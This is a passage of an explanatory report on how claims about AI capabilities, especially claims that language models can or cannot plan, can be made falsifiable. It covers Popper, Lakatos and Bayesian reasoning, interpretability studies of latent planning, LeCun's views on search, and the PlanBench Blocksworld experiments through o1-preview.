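# Falsifiability of AI capability claims and the forecasting of AGI

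## What makes a claim about an AI system's abilities testable?

A claim about what an AI system can do is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches humans across a wide range of mental work, rely heavily on claims about present abilities. Forecasters who expect AGI soon cite what today's systems can do, while those who expect it late or never cite what they cannot. Many of these claims depend on a term such as "planning", "reasoning" or "general intelligence" that rival camps define differently or not at all, so it is hard to say which observation would count against them.

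Suppose a company reports that its newest model produced a timetable with no clashes for a conference of forty speakers. This was the model's sixth draft, and a separate program had found the clashes in the first five and sent them back. A reader who has long believed that such models can plan takes the timetable as proof. Another, who has long believed they cannot, takes the five bad drafts as proof that the model just guessed until the checking program found no clashes. The two readers agree about what happened, but the first uses "planning" to mean arriving at a plan that works, and the second uses it to mean finding one without outside correction. Because neither defined the term before the report came out, both can become more confident in what they already believed.

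The systems in dispute are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example of "the cat jumped on the", from which a predictor can infer a good deal about what comes next. Training on a vast number of such cases improves the network's predictions, and developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further still, largely by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards outputs that score well), to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Whether an old claim about "LLMs" holds can depend on whether the term includes reasoning models.

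A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it did on one occasion. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scaling means increasing the computation, the data or the size of the model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin mean the computation used in training, but other writers also include the computation a model uses while it answers, so the term needs to be defined each time. AGI is an even less precise term. Its definitions differ on the range of work, the level of skill and the reliability they require, and forecast dates depend on which definition is used.

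### Why "can" and "cannot" need different evidence

The usual standard of testability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1959), who wanted science to follow rules that keep its statements open to refutation, as he explains in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. In Popper's example, "It will rain here tomorrow" meets the standard, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could contradict it. On this view, the more outcomes a statement rules out, the more informative it is. Popper thought that unfalsifiable statements could still be meaningful and could later become testable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry recounts his example of Copernicus, whose sun-centred astronomy could not be tested until later astronomers worked out what to look for.

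Falsifiability relies on a logical difference between proving a general claim and refuting it. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, since the next one may be black, but one black swan refutes the claim. Likewise, a theory that implies a false prediction must be false, but a true prediction doesn't show whether the theory is true, because a false theory can also imply true things.

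One genuine success refutes the claim that "no language model can do X". The more optimistic claim that "some model can do X under some prompt" can be proved by one success, but no finite number of failures refutes it, because someone may still write a prompt that works. Researchers use the term elicitation for the search for prompts, tools or training that bring out a model's best performance. A flat "cannot" is therefore easier to refute, unless its author says that no language model can *really* plan and doesn't specify what "really" requires.

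In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that recent reports of LLMs reasoning their way to new science fail Popper's standard because they omit information needed to test them. Readers need the training data to tell a genuine discovery from something the model had already read, perhaps in another language. They also need the transcript to see how much the scientists supplied in their prompts, and the failed attempts to tell a dependable skill from one lucky run in a thousand. If the developer has since updated the model, even the original team may be unable to repeat the result. Mossel would require the training method, the data, the model and the full transcript to be public.

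Those questions are worth asking about any headline, but a claim can be falsifiable without the proposed remedy. A company can keep its training data secret and still make a claim testable by letting outsiders try a frozen version of the model on problems they wrote after its training ended. If the result is a mathematical proof, a computer can check every step, regardless of who or what wrote it. The missing transcript then makes it unclear how much credit the model deserves, but not whether the theorem is true.

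Failures count as evidence against a capability claim once the claim specifies a success rate. A model that succeeds 1% of the time under a given prompt has about a 5% chance of failing 300 independent attempts in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 straight failures are fair evidence that the rate under that prompt is below 1%, though they reveal little about prompts that weren't tried. Sample size matters just as much for higher rates. A model that solves exactly 80% of problems of some type will solve six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time, so a score of six is only weak evidence against a claim of 80%. The same model has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving sixty or fewer out of a hundred, so a score of sixty refutes the claim for practical purposes, though bad luck remains logically possible. Testers have to decide before seeing the score how unlikely a result must be for them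 to reject the claim.

### Turning "LLMs will soon plan" into a claim that can fail

The claim "LLMs will soon plan" is not testable because no result would contradict it. To make it testable, its author has to specify the system, the task, the conditions, the score, the threshold and the date. Together these give an operational definition of "plan", which states the procedure and the result that decide whether the word applies. The details below are invented.

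1. System. "LLMs" could mean one product, most products or anything anyone ever builds. The author settles on "at least one of the five most widely used language models, reasoning models included", each in a version that its developer has frozen for the test.
2. Task. "Plan" becomes "write a sequence of actions that takes a delivery firm from a given starting position to a given goal". A referee writes 200 such problems after the models' training has ended and keeps them secret. This picks one meaning of planning out of several.
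3. Conditions. Each model gets the same published prompt, one attempt per problem and at most an hour of computing time. It gets no human help and no outside planning software. (The two readers of the conference timetable would have had to settle their quarrel here.)
4. Score. A checking program counts the plans in which every step is permitted and the last one reaches the goal. A nearly correct plan earns nothing.
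5. Threshold. The author chooses 160 out of 200, and says whether that figure applies to the score itself or to the model's underlying success rate. The choice matters: a model with a true rate of exactly 80% would fall short of 160 almost half the time by chance alone.
6. Date. "Soon" becomes 31 December 2027.

The claim is now that, on 31 December 2027, at least one of the five most widely used language models, working alone from a published prompt, will solve at least 160 of 200 unseen delivery problems at the first attempt. If a claim says only that some model can do something, no number of failures can refute it. This claim is limited to five models and one prompt, so a referee can test them all in a few days. Popper's own example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a the claim that there is a raven in a stated region of space and time, which people can check by looking there.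 The test results would also settle whether a sceptic is right that none of the five models will reach 160, because that is the negation of the original claim.

A claim can meet all six requirements and still be uninformative if every informed person already expects the system to pass. Rivals may also object that delivery puzzles don't test what they mean by planning. This objection concerns construct validity (the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after), and making the claim more precise cannot remove it. Precision does prevent people from choosing the criteria after they see the results. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask AI researchers to register their hypotheses, experimental designs and analyses in advance, a practice they take from the social sciences, and to use several measures, because the choice of measure alone can make an ability seem to appear suddenly.

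### Explaining away a failed prediction

Suppose all five models fall short. The author can still reply that the prompt was confusing, that the checking program rejected valid plans, or that an hour was too little. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in physics more than a century ago. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, for example about the measuring instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Duhem as saying that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. He argued that a person can keep any belief by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, including to the meanings of words.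 Passes can be disputed too, since a sceptic faced with 170 correct plans can suggest that the problems leaked.

Popper conceded that, logically, "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". He listed changing a definition after the fact as one way to evade disproof. He therefore treated falsifiability as a matter of scientists' conduct as well as a theory's logical form, with scientists committing not to use the evasions that logic permits.

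Adding an assumption to save a theory from a failed prediction can lead to a discovery, but the assumption's logical form doesn't show whether it will. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet must be and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation when Mercury strayed, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

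The philosopher Imre Lakatos concluded in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) that we should judge a whole research programme over time. A programme has a "hard core" of ideas that its supporters will not give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they normally adjust when predictions fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected that the old one did not, and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. The worst adjustment only reinterprets words, removing the contradiction in what Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, called a "merely semantical, unscientific way".

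An excuse for a result in the delivery test is testable if it makes a new prediction. A sceptic who blames a pass on leaked problems predicts that scores will drop on a fresh set, which anyone can check, but one who answers that this was never "real planning" predicts nothing. An optimist who blames a failure on the prompt can make that claim testable by naming a better prompt and saying how far the score will rise. Saying only that some prompt would have worked predicts nothing.

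Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a research programme. He thought that programmes may need decades and that a degenerating one can recover, but he asked its defenders to keep the record public. He also doubted that it was fair to demand, as Popper did, that people name in advance the result that would make them abandon a theory, since some Newtonians could not have answered. This is a reasonable defence for someone with a broad outlook, such as the view that scaling leads to AGI. It does not protect a dated forecast, because the forecast is one prediction drawn from the outlook and can fail while the outlook survives.

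### Evidence that falls short of refutation

Other critics of Popper question whether evidence must refute a hypothesis to count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey objected that conclusive falsification is as hard to achieve as conclusive verification. He argued that scientists in practice do something closer to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis.

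Take two theories about LLMs and one planning test. Theory A gives a pass a probability of 80%, and theory B gives it 20%. A reader who starts at even odds sees the model pass. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, so 1:1 becomes 4:1, and belief in A rises from 50% to 80%:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The pass has not refuted B, which gave it a one-in-five chance, but the reader has learned a good deal. A fail would have lowered belief in A to 20%. A second pass on an independent test would raise the odds in favor of A to 16:1, or about 94%.

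Suppose a pass is 80% likely if A is true and 20% likely if B is true, so that a pass raises belief in A from 50% to 80%. If B's defender then says that B, properly understood, had always made a pass 80% likely, the ratio becomes 1 and belief in A stays at 50%. Even a smaller revision, to 50%, limits belief in A to about 62%. Had B's figure been 80% from the start, neither a pass nor a fail would have favored either claim. By using 20% before the test and 80% after a pass, the defender can gain from a fail but lose nothing from a pass. A's defender could do the same after a fail by lowering A's figure. The calculation is therefore only useful with probabilities that each side gave before the test, and a defender who has not decided what "planning" means cannot give one.

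## What can "planning" mean, and what would show it under each meaning?

Research on language models often uses "planning" to mean one of four things: the output of a list of steps that works, an internal representation of something the model has yet to write, a particular mechanism for choosing actions, or behavior over days or months. Each meaning needs its own test, and passing one test is little evidence that a model would pass the others.

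### Planning as output

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given starting state to a goal. In this field, a plan is that sequence. Researchers usually write the problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), using two files. As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can hold, and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the actual objects, the facts at the start and the goal.

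Suppose a truck stands at a depot and a parcel waits at a mill. The goal is to get the parcel to the harbour. Roads connect the depot to the mill and the mill to the harbour, but no road runs directly from the depot to the harbour. The domain file could define driving like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
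```

The names with question marks are blanks to fill in. The truck can drive only if it is at the first place and a road leads to the second, and afterwards it is at the second place and no longer at the first. With similar definitions for loading and unloading, four steps solve the problem:

1. Drive the truck from the depot to the mill.
2. Load the parcel.
3. Drive the truck from the mill to the harbour.
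4. Unload the parcel.

A program can check this without any judgement about what planning is. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that it can read each action, that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and that the goal holds at the end. A plan that passes all three checks is valid. *GenePlan* (2026) gives the same definition in symbols. If γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, then a plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid when

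γ(…γ(γ(s₀, a₁), a₂)…, aₙ) ∈ S_g,

where s₀ is the starting state and S_g is the set of states in which the goal holds.

Driving straight from the depot to the harbour fails the check because there is no road. Stopping after step 3 breaks no rule, but the parcel is still in the truck, so the plan is invalid. A six-step plan that takes the parcel from the mill to the depot and back before going on to the harbour is valid but wasteful. An optimal plan has the lowest possible cost, which here means the fewest steps.

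Soundness and completeness describe the planner, meaning whatever produces the plans. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. An LLM guarantees neither. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, deal with soundness by running every plan through a checking program called VAL and discarding those that fail. No filter can supply completeness, since it cannot add a plan that the model never found. (The terms vary, too. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) applies "soundness" to a single plan whose steps are possible, whether or not they reach the goal, so the plan that stops after step 3 would count as sound there.)

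Whether a model counts as good at planning can depend on whether any valid plan is enough or the plan must be optimal. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan. By that standard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly written tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner they ran. But in puzzles about stacking blocks, it often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, which works but can take more steps than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still lead decisively at optimal planning.

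The 200-problem delivery test described earlier uses this meaning and accepts any valid plan, however wasteful. Under this meaning, it does not matter how the system found its plans, so a sceptic who accepts the score but says the model "isn't really planning" must be using another meaning.

### Planning as an internal representation

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network may nonetheless already represent a later word, and that representation may influence the words before it, much as a poet may pick a rhyme first and then write a line to fit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call this latent planning, and set two conditions for it:

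- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce a specific word or concept at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits that word or concept.

They illustrate the difference with a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because "is" is the obvious next word even for a model that doesn't know the capital.

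Much earlier work used a weaker test. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, and counted it as evidence of planning if the probe could predict words the model had not yet written. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) draws a similar inference from how well a model's internal activity predicts later tokens. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. Probes can also detect information that the network contains but never uses.

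Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning with a story-writing task in which models had to introduce a new animal in the next sentence. For one model, Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the activity held a plan, the second animal should have appeared, but it appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested. Usually the animal did not change. Some of the plan could have been stored elsewhere in the prompt, but the probe's success was poor evidence that the model was using what the probe had found.

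#### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments covered five models in Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One task used unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". Of the 458 items, 105 needed "an".

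All five models wrote "a" on more than 80% of the items that needed it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models wrote "a" every time, so they got none of the "an" items right. Accuracy on those items rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 80% only at 14B. A parallel task suggests that the small models failed even though they could work out the answer. When a sentence described dogs leaving, they could work out how many remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

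To look for a cause, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's activity as a large set of features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. In the 14B model, they found "accountant" features that were active before the article and fed into features promoting "an". When they set the planning features to zero in cases a model had answered correctly, the probability of the right article fell on the "an" items. They also multiplied the features by five in cases a model had answered wrongly, which sharply raised the probability of "an". This worked even in the 4B and 8B models, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude that those models have "nascent" planning mechanisms. Neither intervention had much effect on "a" items, where the model's default was already right, and amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

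This is strong evidence of latent planning, though over a very short distance. Hanna and Ameisen report the same mechanism in "there is 1 dog left", which they offer against the objection that a model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and so plans nothing. A single unit is much less plausible in the "dog" sentence. The ability was inconsistent, however. On a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model's recall of "la" passed 60%, and switching features off or amplifying them did little, mostly because the models had few planning features for those sentences.

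#### Rhyming couplets

Rhyme allows a test of planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had each model write the second line. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning.

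To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written while they pushed the model towards a new rhyme. They then had the model complete each line while pushing it towards that same rhyme. If the altered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from that line, but it did so about equally often from either. They did find a few features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night", but little sign that the Qwen-3 models plan whole lines.

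In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported both forward and backward planning in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the wording before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Maar and colleagues find the examples persuasive but note that there were few of them and that outsiders cannot repeat the work on a closed model.

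They therefore ran a simpler experiment on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the difference in a model's average activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference to the model's activity at a single token near the end of the first line. The second line then tended to end with the new rhyme. To test backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word with no sign that the text came from a poem. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

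Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", which a probe can read, from a "causally active planning site", where changing the activity changes the rhyme. They looked for both at the line break before the second line. Probes found rhyme information there in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. The other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, relied throughout on the last word of the first line.

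That last word is also where Maar and colleagues' intervention worked on every model. Changing a model's record of the word it must rhyme with is a bit like giving it a different first line, so the new ending is weak evidence that the model had chosen a word in advance. Their case depends more on the test with the deleted first line.

The three studies reach different conclusions about the Qwen-3 family's couplets: that the models plan, that they plan forward but barely backward, and that they have no active plan at the line break. These findings are compatible because the studies address different questions. Maar and colleagues test whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, Hanna and Ameisen test whether an altered line suits a new rhyme better than the original line does, and Ma and Rui examine where the information is located. A headline saying "LLMs plan ahead" could be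 accurate for one study and wrong for another.

A claim that a given representation is a plan fails if removing or replacing it leaves the later word unchanged, or changes that word but not the words leading up to it. Showing that a model has no latent planning is much harder, because the tools may miss features. In the task about dogs, for instance, Hanna and Ameisen found fewer features for the larger numbers and could not tell whether the model lacked them or the transcoders had failed to capture them.

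### Planning as a mechanism

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, uses "planning" for a specific procedure. He describes it in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. The procedure needs a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. To plan, the system specifies a target state and uses optimisation to find actions that lead there. If f is the world model, the problem is roughly to

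choose a₁, …, a_T to minimise the distance between s_T and the target, where s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t).

For the delivery task, such a system would generate several sequences of driving and loading, predict where each would leave the parcel, and pick one that leaves it at the harbour, all before the truck moves.

Prediction and search are separate parts of planning, and either can be the weak one. In an experiment in *IMWM* (2026), a planner with perfect predictions, taken from the real environment, could still fail because it used its limited number of tries on the wrong actions. Good search can also require far fewer imagined runs. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) matched or beat the strongest competing methods with 9 imagined runs per decision, while the strongest of them used 9,000.

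#### Can anything refute "There's no search in a pure LLM"?

LeCun tells Manyika that "There's no search in a pure LLM." He grants that some systems do search, by having an LLM write many candidate answers and a separate network choose the best, but says these are "no longer pure LLMs". That could make his statement true by definition. If any system found to search no longer counts as a pure LLM, no observation can refute the statement.

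LeCun's distinction does suggest a remedy, because he describes a second component that anyone with access to the system could look for. "Pure LLM" could mean a single network that writes one token at a time, with no other program or network rating its output. This definition doesn't mention search, so the claim is now falsifiable. It also covers a case that LeCun's two categories leave unclear. A reasoning model that lists options in its own text, rejects some and continues with another is a pure LLM under this definition, and the open question is whether what it does counts as search.

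Skilled behaviour alone cannot show whether a system uses search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 10 million chess games annotated by Stockfish, a chess program that does search. The network performs no explicit search, yet its blitz rating of 2895 against human players is at grandmaster level. An observer who saw only its moves could easily conclude that it searches as Stockfish does.

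Behaviour can reveal more about the world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned one, and they show how to extract it. The method offers the agent a choice between two goals and records which one it pursues. A competent agent will tend to pick the goal it is more likely to achieve, so enough choices reveal the probabilities that its behaviour reflects. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

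|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101. Handling longer chains of goals requires a more accurate model.

The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent fully observes it, and that its rules never change. Real deliveries would violate these assumptions. The proof also covers only half of LeCun's definition. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent searches through that model when it chooses an action.

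LeCun has made a related claim that is easier to test. He said in a lecture that almost no current "agentic" systems, meaning those that act in the world, can predict the outcomes of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). A tester could have an agent write down, before each action, the state it expects to result, then compare its accuracy with that of a simple rule such as "nothing else will change". The tester would first have to say what counts as a world model, since *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a bare policy for choosing actions can be seen as containing a world model.

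#### Looking for search inside a network

Evidence of search itself has to come from inside the system. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Its designers gave it no explicit world model. The network played better with extra computing time, but Bush and colleagues did not accept this as proof of planning, because other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour.

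Instead they trained probes to read which way the network would later push each box, and watched routes form over its internal steps. In one case the network started with a promising but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could steer the network's moves by altering these internal routes. They concluded that it had learned something close to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network is small and is not an LLM, so the result doesn't refute LeCun. But it shows that a network can learn to search without a built-in search procedure, and it gives an example of what evidence for this looks like.

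Evidence from language models is more mixed. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that does its intermediate reasoning in internal activity instead of text. On multiple-choice questions, the model first spread probability across the options, then came to favor one, and in 32% of cases abandoned it for another. That resembles a search over answers rather than over sequences of actions with predicted results.

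In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took 9,696 reasoning texts that 14 models wrote while playing the board game four-in-a-row, and turned each into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered. One model, run at two levels of effort, built larger trees and won more games at the higher level, so the written search seems to have been useful. But the models searched less than two moves ahead on average, counting each side's move separately, against four to six for humans. Their choices also seemed to depend little on the deeper parts of the trees. A formula that used only the first move of each line predicted every model's choices better than one that used the whole tree. When the researchers deleted paragraphs from the reasoning, they found that the choice of move depended mostly on the paragraphs about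 shallow parts of the tree.

So a pure LLM, as defined above, can write out a search, and at least the shallow part of that search affects what the model does. This refutes LeCun only if he counts search in text as planning, and he would have to say beforehand whether he does. A printed plan or a won game could not refute him on its own. Stronger evidence against him would come from finding alternative action sequences and their predicted results inside a single network, and showing that changing a predicted result changes which sequence the network selects.

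### Planning as conduct

In everyday speech, planning well means pursuing a goal for weeks or months and changing course when circumstances change. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of LLM agents for long tasks, covers planning together with memory and execution, and gives two reasons why a good list of steps may not be enough. First, an agent that chooses among 137 chemistry tools cannot fix the whole sequence at the start, because the right tool may depend on results it doesn't have yet. Second, if an agent predicts far ahead with a world model that hasn't been matched to the real rules, its predictions drift away from what happens.

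A test has to include changes that the agent couldn't have known about. Suppose an agent runs a simulated delivery firm for 90 days. A bridge closes on day 20, and the largest customer moves on day 45. The score is the share of parcels that arrive on time, over many runs with different surprises. Two simple programs run the same firm for comparison, one that never revises its opening schedule and one that deals only with the next order. If the agent does no better than the first, it is not adapting usefully. If it does no better than the second, the score is no evidence that it looks ahead. Either result would count against the claim that it plans.

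This meaning applies to the whole system, including the notes, tools and software around the model. An agent that loses track of its goal because its notes overflow has failed at planning in this sense, even if the underlying model writes excellent delivery plans. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. It measures only part of this kind of planning, because a task can be long without anything unexpected happening.

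### One delivery plan under the four meanings

Suppose an LLM reads a PDDL description of three parcels, one truck and several towns, and prints a 12-step plan at the first attempt, without tools. A checking program accepts every step and confirms that all three parcels arrive. The shortest possible plan has 10 steps.

| Meaning | Verdict on this model | What would count against a claim that it plans |
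|---|---|---|
| Output | Yes for this task, if any valid plan will do. No if the plan must be optimal. One success says little about its success rate. | Too few valid plans on a large set of new tasks |
| Internal representation | Unknown. The model may have represented later steps while it wrote earlier ones, or worked out each step as it came. | Altering the supposed representation of a later step changes neither that step nor the steps leading up to it |
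| Mechanism (LeCun's sense) | Unknown from the plan alone. The model may have searched, or may have learned to produce such plans without searching. | Evidence from inside the model that its choice of steps does not depend on comparing predicted results |
| Conduct | Untested. The model printed a list and never had to carry it out or change it. | Over many simulated months with surprises, it does no better than a fixed schedule or a program that handles one order at a time |

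## What happened to the claim that language models cannot plan?

In the summer of 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University tested OpenAI's early LLM GPT-3 on simple planning problems. The group published the results as *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Kambhampati (2024) recalls in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that most claims that LLMs could reason were still anecdotal at the time. The group used "plan" to mean automated planning, where a program can check each answer, so its claim that LLMs can't plan was falsifiable.

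### Stacking blocks under false names

The group expanded its tests into a benchmark, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). They objected that most evidence of planning by LLMs came from everyday tasks, where planning is hard to distinguish from retrieval. A model asked for a wedding plan, for example, can adapt one of the many it has read. PlanBench uses the kinds of problem found in the International Planning Competition (IPC), a contest for planning programs, and puts the full rules in the prompt. It has eight types of question, including finding an optimal plan, checking someone else's plan and replanning after an unexpected change. Most of the later debate has been about the type that asks for any valid plan.

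The best-known task is Blocksworld. A hand moves one block at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one PlanBench example, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Four steps are enough: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, stack it on red. GPT-4 took six steps because it first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. The plan was still valid, so it counted as a success.

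*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with three to five blocks each. Of 50 human volunteers given one problem each, 39 solved theirs.

GPT-4 might have solved the 210 problems it solved by drawing on what it had read about stacking things, so the researchers changed the names. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", an empty hand became "harmony", and an object on top of another "craved" it. The preconditions and effects stayed the same, so a solver that used only the stated rules would do just as well. (Drew McDermott had introduced such disguises to the planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of a particular domain.) GPT-4's score fell from 210 to 1 with the misleading words, and to 0 with random strings. Valmeekam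 and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change".

A drop in score after renaming doesn't by itself show that a model cannot plan, because a solver could use both the rules and the hints that names provide. People would probably also make more mistakes if an action were called "feast", but the human volunteers saw only the ordinary version, so their scores can't confirm this. However, GPT-4 solved almost none of the renamed problems, so there was little success that planning could explain.

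### Faked and principled reasoning

Kambhampati calls what LLMs do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct likely text word by word from patterns in their training data. He wants to know whether an LLM can do "principled reasoning", which would let it establish from first principles that its guess is right, and not whether it can fake reasoning by getting correct answers from memory and patterns. He compares the problem to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. When the question was new, interviewers could learn something about a candidate's reasoning from the answer, but now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied interview questions.

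Obfuscation made this distinction testable. Kambhampati also ruled out two kinds of evidence of planning. One was success after hints from a person, who might steer the model towards an answer they already know. The other was improvement through fine-tuning, meaning further training on solved planning problems. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, after which it solved 122 of the 600 test problems. Kambhampati accepted that more training might produce better guesses, but he thought this would only turn planning into retrieval.

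Excluding human hints is a sensible control, but excluding trained skills makes the claim harder to falsify, because everything an LLM can do comes from training. If any skill acquired through training can count as retrieval, a high score is never evidence against the claim. The claim remains testable only if its defenders agree to some independent test, such as obfuscation, and accept the result.

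Kambhampati's preferred alternative is an "LLM-Modulo" system, in which an LLM proposes plans and a separate program checks them. In 2023, his group tried this on 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed. GPT-4 received the checker's error reports and solved 41 of the problems within 15 rounds. When the problems used misleading names, it solved only 5 of 50. The conference timetable at the start of the report is a similar case. Kambhampati argues that in such systems the checker certifies the plan and the LLM only supplies candidates.

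### How o1 became a different kind of model

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. About a week later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported its results on the same 600 problems. The best ordinary LLM, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6% on Blocksworld. No ordinary LLM had reached 5% on the version with misleading names, although GPT-4 reached 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the names back into blocks. o1-preview scored 97.8% on Blocksworld, 52.8% on the version with misleading names, and 37.3% on the version with random strings.

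o1-preview did much worse on longer problems. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, all needing at least 20 steps, it scored 23.6%. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

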